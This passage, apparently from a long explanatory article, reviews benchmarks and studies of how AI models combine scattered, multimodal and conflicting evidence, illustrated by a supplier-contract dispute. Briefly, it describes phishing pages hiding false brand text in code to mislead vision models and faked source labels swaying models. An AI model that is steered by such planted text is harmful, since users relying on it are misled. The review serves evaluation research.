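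The study was observational and didn't vary the position of the evidence or the number of steps within a given question, so questions with scattered evidence may be harder for some other reason. For instance, a question about a whole novel tends to have scattered evidence and also to need more judgement than one about a table. Qin and colleagues recommend experiments that hold the evidence and the reasoning fixed and vary the surrounding text.

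For a buyer, a high average on LURCH is evidence that a model can handle ordinary questions about inputs of around 100,000 tokens, and that its performance won't drop sharply when the evidence is somewhat more scattered. It is weaker evidence that the model can answer the question about the supplier file, because that question has a depth of four, which is unusual in LURCH, and one of the pieces it needs is a photograph.

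### Moving the pieces apart

Tian, Li and colleagues introduced an earlier benchmark, LongPiBench, in *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (2024). Using tasks that need several pieces of evidence, they directly varied both where the pieces appeared and how far apart they were. They tested five commercial and six open models. Most coped well with relevant pieces in the middle of the input, but the spacing between the pieces significantly affected their performance.

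This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation across different questions, because the task stays the same while the layout changes. It also supports the direction of the LURCH result on dispersion. It doesn't establish how large the effect is today, since the models are from 2024 and MRCR scores alone show how much long-input performance has changed since then. Spreading pieces out always changes the position of at least some of them, so an experimenter has to compare several layouts before attributing a drop in performance to the distance between pieces.

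The reviewer can test this on her own file by asking her question twice at the same total length, once with the clause, the email, the log and the photograph where they are, and once with all four side by side. If the model gets the condition about sealed crates right only when the four are together, she can then move the group to the start, the middle and the end of the file. If the model succeeds in all three places, it has trouble with the spacing between the pieces. One run of each test could mislead her, so she should repeat them with a few similar questions whose answers she already knows.

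## Testing whether a model combines text, images, sound and video

Only the photograph shows that the pumps arrived on open pallets, so a model that reads every word of the supplier file can still apply the wrong deadline. To find the right deadline, it has to relate the photograph, which contains no words, to a sentence in an email. This is harder to test than combining two passages of text, because the model may answer wrongly only because it misread the picture, or answer correctly without needing the picture.

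### Questions that no single modality can answer

A test of whether a model combines modalities is valid only if its questions can't be answered from one modality alone. Asking which deadline applied comes closer to meeting this condition than asking whether the supplier broke the contract, but a model can still guess between the two dates without using the photograph and be right half the time.

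A tester can remove that advantage by varying the email and the photograph together. One version of the email grants the extension if the pumps arrive in sealed crates, and the other grants it if they arrive on open pallets. The tester then pairs each email with each of two photographs:

| | Photograph of sealed crates | Photograph of open pallets |
|---|---|---|
| Email requires sealed crates | 15 March | 1 March |
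| Email requires open pallets | 1 March | 15 March |

Each email is paired with each deadline once, and so is each photograph. A model that consistently relies on only the email or only the photograph will therefore get exactly two of the four cases right, and a model that guesses every time has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right.

Published benchmarks mostly consist of separate questions, so researchers check them by removing inputs. *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 models the questions from three image-and-text benchmarks in four forms: with both the image and the text, only the image, only the text, and neither. It analysed the results with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that uses a table of right and wrong answers to estimate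 how hard each question is and how able each candidate is.

Their version, M3IRT, splits difficulty and ability into parts. Somewhat simplified, it predicts

log-odds of a right answer = base + i × image + t × text + i × t × cross

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. The value of i is 1 if the model receives the image and 0 if it doesn't, and t does the same for the text, so the cross term counts only when the model has both. Suppose the base is −2, the image and the text add 0.5 each, and the cross term adds 3. The model is then right 12% of the time with neither input, 18% with either one and 88% with both. Without the cross term, it would be right 27% of the time with both.

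One question with a low cross term asks which kind of line gives an impression of calm, like the lines of the ocean and open prairies. Anyone can answer "horizontal" without seeing the picture. A question with a high cross term shows a graph of a duck's velocity and asks at which labelled point the duck stopped moving forward. Answering it requires both the graph and the text.

Uebayashi and colleagues write that current benchmarks are full of shortcut questions, but they did not count them. Instead, they planted bad questions by swapping images and texts between questions, until these made up half of each benchmark, and tested whether the selection method could avoid them. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions, a simpler variant of the method chose a tenth of the questions, and only 4% of those were planted. The models' ranking on the chosen questions had a correlation of 0.96 with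 their ranking on the original benchmark, compared with 0.77 for a random tenth. About 31% of the random tenth were planted questions, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that half of the benchmark was planted.

The fitted numbers for single models and questions are less reliable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated ability to combine image and text is 0.0 on MMMU and 3.1 on MathVista, a mathematics benchmark. The cross terms were also poor predictors of how much people gained from seeing both inputs. The correlation was 0.35 on the third benchmark, at most 0.09 on MMMU and negative on MathVista, although the people in the study did badly on MMMU and MathVista. Raw scores with and without each input are easier to interpret.

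Cai, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *CrossModalQA*, report such scores for 1,863 questions about Wikipedia articles and images. Each question is supposed to need both. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got the following percentages exactly right when it received no evidence, the right texts, the right images, or both:

| What the question requires | No evidence | Texts | Images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
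| Identify something from its looks, then use text | 20.2 | 75.7 | 30.9 | 77.3 |
| Identify something from text, then look at it | 29.8 | 31.1 | 66.6 | 64.2 |
| Go from image to text to another image | 37.2 | 39.4 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Find what several pictured things share | 21.7 | 81.1 | 43.5 | 82.9 |
| Pick the members of a set that look a certain way | 8.3 | 17.0 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| All questions | 24.3 | 49.8 | 50.2 | 66.1 |

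For every kind of question, one modality alone did about as well as both, or better. The bottom row shows a gap only because the useful modality differs from one kind of question to the next. Cai and colleagues conclude from that row that the questions need both modalities, but the other rows suggest otherwise.

The evidence reveals part of the answer. If a question describes a flag and asks when the country became independent, the right article already names the country, so the model no longer has to recognise the flag. Cai and colleagues make this point about the questions that end in an image. CrossModalQA may still be a good test of searching through mixed collections. The two search systems they tried got 14–19% of answers exactly right and did worse than GPT-4o with no evidence. One found at least one relevant item for 71% of questions but on average found only 32% of the relevant items.

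The set questions are difficult even when the model has all the evidence. GPT-4o gave an exact match, with every right item and no wrong ones, for 29.2% of them. With partial credit it scored 56.6. If the reviewer had forty loading-bay photographs and asked a model of that age which deliveries came on open pallets, she should expect a list that is partly right.

### Six ways of spreading the facts

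*Compose and Fuse* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses invented facts so that models cannot rely on what they already know. The model might receive a fact such as "Erin is friendly" as a sentence, as synthetic speech or as a simple labelled diagram. The rules, for example that friendly people are purple, are always in text. The model chooses one of four conclusions, so guessing would score 25%.

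The researchers spread the facts over text, image and audio in six ways:

- **Equivalence.** All three modalities contain the same fact.
- **Alternative.** Each contains a different fact, and any one of them is enough.
- **Entailment.** Each contains one link of a chain, such as bouncy, therefore bright, therefore friendly, therefore purple.
- **Independence.** One contains the deciding fact and the others contain irrelevant ones.
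- **Complementary.** Each contains one of three facts that the rule requires together.
- **Contradictory.** Each supports a different conclusion, so there is no right answer, and the result shows only which modality a model tends to follow.

They ran 1,000 items per condition on four open models with 5.6 to 8 billion parameters: Baichuan-Omni-1.5, Qwen2.5-Omni, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and Phi-4 Multimodal. For comparison, they also put the evidence into a single modality. These are the average percentages of right answers:

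| Condition | Image only | Audio only | Text only | Spread over all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | 81.0 | 79.8 | 96.4 | 90.7 |
| Alternative | 86.0 | 83.9 | 97.0 | 98.7 |
| Entailment | 86.0 | 84.9 | 96.0 | 77.9 to 83.2 |
| Independence | 65.3 | 74.7 | 94.5 | 70.3 |
| Complementary | 73.2 | 82.4 | 94.6 | 52.0 |

Only the complementary condition tests evidence integration, and it has by far the lowest score. It is also well designed, because a model that overlooks one fact is led to a wrong option. For example, under one rule, a person who is friendly, purple and red is clean, and the rules for the wrong options cover people with exactly two of those qualities.

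Three of the four models did far worse with one fact in each modality than with all three facts in any single modality. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 98.8% with text, 98.8% with audio and 87.5% with images, but 49.9% with the mixture. If its mistakes were all independent misreadings, it would have scored about 95% on the mixture (the cube root of 0.988 × 0.988 × 0.875). Baichuan fell to 30.2%, barely above guessing. The exception was Phi-4, which scored 79.1%, about the same as on images alone.

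Spreading a chain of facts over three modalities lowered scores by 7 to 13 points, depending on where the last fact was, compared with runs that contained only that fact. The last fact is enough to give the answer, since a model that knows Erin is friendly can conclude from that alone that she is purple. The drop therefore shows that related but unnecessary material in other modalities can lead a model to wrong answers. Wang and colleagues take it as evidence that models struggle with chains that cross modalities, but a model could answer without following the chain.

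The gain in the alternative condition doesn't require any combining either, since a model can miss two of the facts and still answer from the third. A model might also do well without reading any of the facts, by choosing the conclusion that comes up most often in the rules. In the example the paper prints, three of the six rules lead to the right option and only one leads to each wrong option. Testing models on the rules without the facts would show how much this shortcut helps.

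In the independence condition, irrelevant images and recordings lowered accuracy even when the deciding fact was in text, to 80.2% from 94.5% when everything was in text. Repeating a fact in other modalities did not help two of the models and lowered the other two models' accuracy by more than 11 points compared with text alone. Wang and colleagues found a similar but smaller loss on IsoBench, which presents real mathematical problems, graphs and board positions both as text and as images. The four models averaged 66.2% with text alone, 58.7% with the image alone and 63.6% with both.

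Judging by these results, a small model working on the supplier file would gain nothing from a scan of the warehouse log alongside the typed version, and might do slightly worse. Adding a dozen photographs of other deliveries would make it less reliable, even on a question that the emails answer. The model would also misjudge which deadline applied more often than its reading of the email or the photograph alone would suggest, because that question requires both.

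### Recognise first, then reason

Wang and colleagues identify two bottlenecks. The models can recognise facts and reason from them separately, but have trouble doing both at once (task composition). They also weigh the modalities badly when combining them (fusion).

The evidence for the first comes from three of the models in the independence condition. They nearly always identified which fact was in the input, and they reasoned well when all the facts were in text. Their accuracy dropped when they had to both identify the facts and reason about them with mixed inputs. It rose substantially in all three models when the task was split into two prompts. In the first, the model had to list all the facts in the image, the audio and the text. The second added the rules and the question, with the list still in view.

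The original prompt already told the models to think step by step, so written reasoning alone was not enough. The explicit instruction to list the facts seems to have caused the improvement, probably because the list turns every fact into text, the modality in which these models reason best. The second step is then almost the same as the text-only condition, with the facts close to the question. If so, translating the facts into text helps at least as much as separating two tasks, but the experiment doesn't measure the two effects separately.

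A list can also contain errors that don't affect the score. In the printed example, Qwen2.5-Omni listed all three facts correctly but credited each to the wrong source. It still gave the right answer, because the rules don't depend on where a fact came from. In a contract dispute the source matters a lot, because a photograph of the crates is stronger evidence than a supplier's statement that they were sealed.

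Splitting the task also helps diagnose errors. Suppose the model describes the pallets correctly when asked about the photograph, and picks the right deadline when the reviewer replaces the photograph with the sentence "the pumps arrived on open pallets". The model can then do each part separately. If it still picks the wrong deadline when given the photograph itself, that is strong evidence, but not proof, that it fails to use what the photograph shows when choosing the deadline. The same limit applies to direct questions about text.

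To study the fusion bottleneck, the researchers looked at attention. A simple classifier could tell from the attention weights alone whether a fact had arrived as text, image or audio, and most of that information was in the first four layers. This shows that the model treats the modalities differently, but not that it treats them unfairly. The researchers got better evidence by changing those layers' temperature, a number that divides the match scores before the model turns them into weights. Raising the temperature, which spreads attention more evenly, significantly improved accuracy. Doing the same in later layers had little effect. Attention also only moderately indicated which facts were useful and which were irrelevant.

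### Real clips, with missing or misleading pieces

That study used diagrams with words printed on them, which are unusually easy images, and a clear synthetic voice. *C3PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026) started with real videos, photographs and recordings. For each one, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a question and described the other media it needed, and other models generated the speech, sounds and pictures. The dataset has about 3,400 samples built on 25 templates, each setting out how the pieces relate.

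Eleven templates test composition, where the answer is spread over several media. In one, a silent video shows a whole procedure while a voice describes only the later steps, and the question asks for the step the voice left out. The other 14 test conflict, such as when a voice confidently gives the wrong cause for an event whose real cause is visible in the video.

The questions are meant to be unanswerable if any one medium is missing. Gemini had to check this as it wrote them, and a Qwen model checked again afterwards. Both checks rely on a model's prediction of what would happen without the sound or the picture, which is weaker evidence than removing the sound or the picture and counting the right answers. The paper's example of the silent-video template shows the risk. The voice begins with chopping vegetables, and the missing step is washing them, which many people would guess without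 watching the video.

Models answer in a few words and another model marks the answers. These are some of the scores, in per cent, with higher tiers for more complex combinations of media:

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Omni | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition, tier 1 | 73.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 |
| Composition, tier 2 | 74.0 | 53.2 | 29.0 |
| Composition, tier 3 | 51.1 | 18.9 | 4.3 |
| Conflict, tier 1 | 74.9 | 42.0 | 30.3 |
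| Conflict, tier 2 | 65.0 | 36.7 | 12.0 |
| Conflict, tier 3 | 85.6 | 77.8 | 66.1 |
| Conflict, tier 4 | 89.6 | 15.6 | 4.3 |
| All | 73.2 | 44.0 | 27.8 |

People scored 88.6% on 250 samples, with one answer for each, which the researchers chose to cover the range of difficulty evenly. The models answered the whole set, which has a different mix of difficulty, so the 15-point gap between people and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the comparison, is only approximate. Gemini 3.1 Pro may also have an advantage on questions that another Gemini model wrote. It dates from February 2026, so the scores are limited evidence about the leading models released since.

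Gemini's 51% on the hardest composition tier is weak evidence that adding a third medium makes combining harder in general. The tier has only 47 items, so chance alone gives the score a margin of about 14 points either way. All 47 items also come from a single template, a question about the appearance of a reference object, so the drop could be due to that template and have little to do with the number of media. The template is clearly difficult, since the other Gemini models and every open model scored even lower on these items.

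Scores also vary widely between templates in the conflict half. Ten open models averaged 61.6% on one template and 5.5% on another, although both involve a misleading voice. The easier template includes a disclaimer about part of the evidence, such as a statement that a ruler in the picture is only illustrative, and a still image that shows which is right when sound and video disagree. The harder template, the one with the false cause, has no disclaimer or third source, so the model must work out from the video what happened and reject what the voice says.

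One sample is close to the supplier case. A spoken log entry says that someone has stored a container of basil paste safely, while the video shows a person opening the fridge to take something out. Asked whether the footage supports the log entry, the model wrongly answered "yes". By the same pattern, a weak model would do fairly well if an email warned that one of the photographs was from another delivery, but would probably do badly if the warehouse log said "crates sealed" and only the photograph showed otherwise.

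### How models fail, and what attention can show

Mukherjee and colleagues sorted the ten open models' wrong answers by cause. Between 86% and 95% were cases of dominance, in which the model based its answer on one modality and ignored the rest. In the other 5–14%, the model used several modalities but combined them incompletely. The count excludes Gemini, which made the same kinds of mistakes. In one video, a rider tumbles down a sandy slope because the nose of the board digs in. The voice says that the front of the board snapped off, and Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated that claim.

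If text dominated in the supplier case, the model would confidently state that the deadline was 15 March and quote the email. Only the conclusion would be false, and nothing in the answer would suggest that the model had overlooked a photograph. The reviewer would more easily catch an answer that mentioned the open pallets but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

The text dominance category also includes answers that come from the model's prior expectations, and the text in C3PO is mostly just the question. Among the six templates the paper gives details for, text dominance errors are most common in the one with the false cause. Many of those errors may be guesses about what usually happens in such a scene.

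To find out why, the researchers measured how four small models divide their attention. In three of them, text and formatting markers received about 87% or more of the attention, and image and audio received the rest. In the fourth, Gemma-3n, image and audio received roughly twice as much as in the others. These measurements aren't enough to conclude that the first three models barely use the image.

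The researchers recorded attention while the models were describing the image and the audio, not while they were answering the questions. Attention to sinks such as the first token would count as attention to text. Each model divided its attention in almost the same way on composition and conflict samples, even though its accuracy on the two could be quite different. Videos were too large to include.

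A second measurement is more interesting. It asks how evenly a model spreads its attention over text, audio and image in its middle layers, using entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is each modality's share. The entropy H is 0 if one modality has the entire share and 1.58 bits if three modalities split it evenly. Gemma-3n's average shares of about 73%, 15% and 12% give 1.1 bits. In three models, entropy was higher on samples the model answered correctly than on those it got wrong. The difference ranged from 0.05 to 0.17 bits and was statistically clear in five of six comparisons.

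Mukherjee and colleagues read this as a sign that models fail when they commit to one modality too early. That is plausible, and it fits Wang and colleagues' finding that flattening attention raised accuracy. But flattening worked in the first four layers and had little effect in the middle ones, where C3PO finds its signal. The entropy result is also only a correlation. A clear, detailed recording may both draw more attention to the audio and make the question easier to answer. Flattening attention on C3PO's questions would test the explanation much better.

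### Long documents with prose, tables and charts

People are more likely to give a model a long PDF than a riddle about a video clip, and PDFs also mix modalities, since much of what matters may be in a table or chart. *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,124 questions about 273 documents, which average 51 pages. More than half of the questions need evidence from several pages, and 78 have no answer in the document. The model has to list the pages it relied on, mark the regions on them, state the facts it found there, and then answer.

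Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 78.9% of questions correctly, Claude Opus 4.7 76.0% and GPT-5.4 62.7%. Accuracy fell as the largest gap between neighbouring evidence pages grew and as the evidence split into more clusters. The number of evidence pages predicted accuracy less consistently. These results agree with what Qin and colleagues found for dispersion in text, although they measured the whole span of the evidence and DocScope measures the largest single gap. As in their study, questions with scattered evidence may also be harder for other reasons.

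The researchers then gave four models increasing amounts of help, starting with the right pages, then the right regions, and finally the facts written out in words. The right pages raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 4.1 points and that of Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model, by 11.6. The regions added little. The written facts brought the largest gain for every model, raising Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 92.0%, from about 70% with no help, and Ministral3-8B, the smallest of the four, to 78.6%.

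Feng and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is getting accurate facts out of the page. Their examination of nearly 200 errors supports this, because when a model had found roughly the right place but still got the facts wrong, it had usually misread a table, a chart or some print. However, some of the gain from giving models written facts came from people having selected only the statements needed for the answer, so the model no longer had to decide which row of a table was relevant. The 8% of answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 still got wrong when given the written facts are closer to pure failures of reasoning, apart from any errors in the reference answers.

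The result also helps explain why the form in which a model receives a page matters. Extracted text works well for prose, because it contains every word and doesn't depend on the sharpness of an image, but it works badly for charts. Software can extract a caption and the axis labels, but the height of an unlabelled bar exists only in the picture. A model that relies on the extracted text may answer from the caption or mistake a number on the axis for a measurement. Tables fall in between, because extraction usually preserves the numbers but may lose their arrangement in rows and columns.

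*BRIDGE* (Xiang, Han and Ding, 2026) is a benchmark of 11,857 questions about 262 computer science papers, with answers rated from 0 to 5 by a model. Scores were lowest when the main evidence was a table. ChatGPT-5 averaged 4.63 when it was prose, 4.54 when it was a figure and 4.10 when it was a table. Gemini 3 had a wider gap, averaging 4.25 for prose and 3.37 for tables. Comparison questions were the hardest type for most of the models, and they may rely on tables more often, which would explain part of the difference.

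Ratings were also lower when the last piece of evidence was deeper in the paper. ChatGPT-5 scored 4.69 when that piece was on the first two pages and 3.88 when it was on pages 11 to 20. A question whose evidence is all on page 15 counts as deep but not as scattered. Questions with three or more steps scored no lower than those with two. Gemini's rating fell by 1.7 points on the five-point scale when it received the three pages that a search system ranked highest instead of the whole paper. Many questions need two or three particular pages, and missing one can spoil the answer.

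The supplier file has most of the features that these studies associate with mistakes. The clause is on page 12, and the photograph may be hundreds of pages away. The delivery date is in a table, where the model could take it from the wrong row. The answer also depends on a comparison. DocScope's results suggest that typing out the relevant facts would help most, but a reviewer who had already found those facts would have little need for the model to read the file.

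A reviewer could ask the model to show its evidence, as DocScope does. GPT-5.4 gave complete evidence for only 29% of its correct answers, the best rate of any model in the study. The evidence was partly reliable for another 52% and completely unreliable for 19%. Some of these answers may rest on evidence that the model used but described badly, or on another page that supports the same fact, but the reviewer can't tell which from the answer.

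## Testing what a model does when its sources disagree

Suppose the warehouse log lists the pumps as "crates sealed", but the photograph shows them loose on open pallets. The log and the photograph can't both be right, so a model has to weigh one against the other before it can apply the condition in the email. A good reader would weigh each source by its reliability and count a claim only once, however many documents repeat it. If that didn't settle the conflict, the reader would point it out.

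### What a good reader would conclude

Suppose a claim is initially as likely to be true as false, and two sources report it. Each source is four times as likely to report the claim if it is true as if it is false. If the sources are independent, these ratios multiply, so the odds that the claim is true are 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. If the second source copied the first, it adds no evidence, and the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%.

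When sources disagree, double counting can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the log favours "sealed" 4 to 1 and the photograph favours "open" 9 to 1. The odds that the crates were sealed are 4 to 9, or 31%. Suppose the supplier's delivery note also lists sealed crates, but the warehouse clerk filled in the log from that note. The probability should stay at 31%. A reader who treats the note and the log as independent gets 16 to 9, or 64%, and wrongly concludes that the supplier met the condition.

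If two independent, equally reliable sources contradict each other, the odds return to what they were before either was read. The right answer is then that the file doesn't settle the matter, and it should include what each source reports.

The harm from double counting grows with the number of copies. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) simulated programs that estimate a quantity from several reports and give a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. With one report, the range contained it 94% of the time. With 32 reports from a single origin, a program that treated them as independent gave a range that was far too narrow and contained the true value only 26% of the time. For a program that kept track of origins, the rate stayed between 85% and 94%.

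### Which document a model follows

Early work on contradictory documents focused more on what they contained than on who wrote them. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan and colleagues (2024) collected real web pages that give opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. A page's relevance to the question affected a model's answer much more than its style did, including features people may find convincing, such as scientific references.

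In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how sources affect which of two conflicting values a model favours. They gave 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and products. The tables in each pair gave different but equally plausible values for one detail, such as a date of birth. They then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much the probability of each answer changed. Models favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

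That ranking is a reasonable default, but source labels are easy to fake. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the claimed source of evidence changes how much weight a model gives it, even when nothing in the input verifies the claim. A supplier could exploit this by putting "official inspection record" at the top of its own note.

A source's track record is better evidence of its reliability than its title. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested whether models act on track records when two sources disagree. In each scenario, one source had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers asked the model which source had the better record and, in a separate prompt, which report to accept. They then swapped the records and left everything else the same.

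A record of 4 out of 8 is no better than a coin toss, so a reader with nothing else to go on would always accept the other source's report. Her choices would therefore shift by 100 percentage points after the swap. These are some of the results for 300 closely matched scenarios, including the effect of changing the order of the reports in the text, which should be zero:

| Model | Identified the better record (%) | Shift when records swap (points) | Shift when text order changes (points, either direction) |
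|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 8.2 |

All seven models could nearly always tell which source was more reliable, but only some of them acted on it. A tester who asked only which source was more reliable would have rated the models equally good. Liu and Liu found the same gap between stating a risk and letting it affect advice, but here a long input can't explain it. When the scenario included a trusted record that settled the dispute, all seven models were at least 96% accurate, so they differ mainly when the evidence is unresolved.

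Zhang and colleagues then tried to close the gap in three Qwen models by adding to the prompt. For Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts in prose raised the effect of swapping the records from 1 point to 26. Arranging the same facts as a structured record made no further difference, but adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64 points. Qwen3.6-27B reached 65 points. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, never moved by more than 0.6 points. So a 27-billion-parameter model may need an explicit instruction to use what it can already identify, and a smaller one may not use it even with that instruction.

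### Repetition and shared origins

Schuster and colleagues also tested what happens when social media users contradict a government agency. With one table on each side, the models favoured the agency. The researchers then strengthened the social media side in three ways:

| Change | Average shift towards social media (points) |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.9 |
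| One user, with the same table printed twice | 30.0 |
| Two users, named together above a single table | 6.2 |

Printing the table twice reversed the models' preference for the agency, even though it added no new source. Naming a second user above a single copy of the table barely changed their preference. The models were responding much more to repeated text than to the number of sources. This is nearly the opposite of what a good reader would do, which is to give some extra weight to a second user, if the two users were independent, and none to a second copy.

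Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. In Gemma-3-4B, training combined with a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition in disputes between agencies and social media users from 33 points to 7. All these figures come from the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options, without any written reasoning, so a model that reasons first might do better.

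Zhang and colleagues found much less sensitivity to repetition alone, at least in one newer model. Repeating a report shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2 points, and having a second person pass on the same report shifted them by 6. When the second person's report came from a separate observation, the choices shifted a further 59 points. This is close to what a good reader would do. The corresponding shift for a separate observation was 75 points for GPT-5.4 and 42 for GPT-6 Sol. Zhang's scenarios describe where each report came from, which may explain much of the difference from Schuster's results.

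The effect depends on the test conditions, though. In another part of the same test, which also varied the sources' records and the quality of their evidence, the origin of the reports changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points.

These experiments show whether an answer changes, but not whether it changes by the right amount. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) checks the amount by using cases with an exact answer. In each case, two sources each produce three reports about a yes-or-no fact, and every report has a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied how much reports from the same source shared their errors, from fully independent to identical, and told the model these figures.

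If a claim starts at even odds, three agreeing reports with independent errors raise its probability to 86%, while three copies of one report raise it to 65%. Partly correlated reports fall in between. If the correctness of two reports from one source has a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports count as much as 1.7 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.6, they count as much as 1.3.

Across 2,976 cases each, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave probabilities within 0.001 of the exact answer in all but three. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three copies of a report as about 2.9 independent reports, which from even odds would give a probability of about 86% instead of 65%. GPT-6 Luna mostly gave the reports too little weight, so its answers stayed too close to the starting odds. Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning switched off and the other two with it on, so the gap may be due more to that setting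 than to model size.

A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. Opus and Sol followed it in every case but gained nothing from it, and they did worse whenever the reports weren't full copies, because they discarded real evidence. For Haiku, the instruction reduced the average squared error from 0.031 to 0.001 when the reports were copies, but raised it from 0.014 to 0.043 when their errors were independent. Whether a model follows the instruction is therefore a poor guide to whether the instruction helps. Users can find that out by comparing the model's answers with and without it on cases with known answers.

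Strong models can thus avoid double counting when they are told how the reports depend on each other, but real files seldom include that information. When the researchers replaced the exact figures on dependence with verbal descriptions, Opus matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, compared with all 998 before. Neither model could have worked out the exact figure from a verbal description, so the drop isn't a failure of reasoning, but it shows how much the earlier result depended on the information supplied. In the supplier file, the model would first have to discover that the clerk copied the log from the delivery note, perhaps from a shared spelling mistake or unusual phrase. None of these experiments tests whether models can discover such a link.

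### Whether models report the conflict

Most of these tests make the model choose a side, so they don't show whether it would have mentioned the disagreement. Schuster and colleagues partly addressed this by adding a third option, "Can't be answered". This was the only defensible answer when the two tables named no sources, because nothing favoured either value. Seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 3%, and only Qwen2.5-32B gave it more than 50%. Larger models in the Qwen and Llama families chose it more often than the smallest ones, but OLMo-2 32B gave it only 0.2% despite its size.

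A drop in confidence would be a weaker sign that a model had detected a conflict. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that conflicting evidence tended to lower models' confidence, but the effect wasn't statistically significant. Only GPT-4o, when it stated its confidence in its answer, became both less confident and less accurate.

A user can also ask the model to point out where its sources disagree. *ConflictScore* (2026), a method for measuring how models handle contradictory documents, includes a prompt for reports that instructs the model to hedge where the evidence varies, attribute information to particular documents, acknowledge conflicting viewpoints and avoid definite claims unless several documents consistently support them. An answer in that form would be much more useful to the reviewer than a "yes" or "no", because she could then look at the photograph herself.

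### When text contradicts an image

The photograph and the log also differ in form, since one is an image and the other is text. In *Words or Vision* (2025), Deng, Cao and colleagues took questions that a model could answer from an image and added a short description that was true, false or irrelevant. The prompt warned that the text might contain errors. The researchers coined the phrase "blind faith in text" for the models' tendency to follow the text when it conflicted with the image.

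These are some results for everyday photographs. The last column covers cases where the model gave one answer when given only the text and a different one when given only the image. It shows how often the model gave the text-only answer when given both, excluding answers that matched neither.

| Model | Accuracy without added text (%) | Accuracy with false text (%) | Followed the false text (%) |
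|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 29.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0 | 42.9 | 67.6 |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1 | 25.5 | 82.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 85.5 |

These models date from around 2024, and trust in text was far from universal among them. False text did not reduce Claude Sonnet's accuracy. Qwen2-VL-7B lost 35 points of accuracy but followed the text in only 29% of these cases, which suggests that conflicting sources can lead a model to give an answer that neither source supports.

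Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text reduced its use of the text only from 16.8% to 14.2% on average. Phi-3.5 followed the text more when the text came before the image. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples had a much larger effect and raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with false text from 29% to 71%.

The practical risk is clearest in a task where models had to identify the brand behind a website from a screenshot and the page's code. Phishing sites can hide a false brand name in the code. When the code contained such text, the accuracy of Molmo-7B-D, an open model, fell from 87% to 41%, while GPT-4o's didn't fall.

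Four months later, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, reported the opposite tendency in some models. They paired pictures with false captions, such as a dog with "a photo of a cat", and asked either what the picture showed or what the caption said. Two of the four models they tested, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision, lost far more accuracy when reporting the caption, often naming the object in the picture instead. Qwen2.5-VL was fairly balanced on most of the picture sets but followed the captions on two of them.

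Deng and colleagues always asked for the answer that the image supported, so their test couldn't detect whether a model relied too much on images. Hua and colleagues asked for the answer that each modality supported in turn, which could reveal a bias in either direction but also tested whether the model followed the instruction.

Hua and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. On one set of pictures, these classifiers could identify both the object in the picture and the object in the caption. Using activations from the last layers, they could also tell almost perfectly whether the two agreed. A model can therefore contain information about a conflict between its sources without showing any sign of it in its answer. The classifiers don't show whether the model uses that information.

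*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested three open models on pictures whose objects they had first counted correctly. The researchers then asked the models to describe each picture, using a prompt that gave too high a number, such as "the four waterlilies" for a picture of three. The models adopted the false number in roughly 20–40% of cases when the picture showed two to four objects, and in as much as 80–90% when it showed more. The models had also been less certain of their original counts for these larger groups, which suggests that false text has more influence when the visual evidence is weak.

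### An attempt to reconcile the findings

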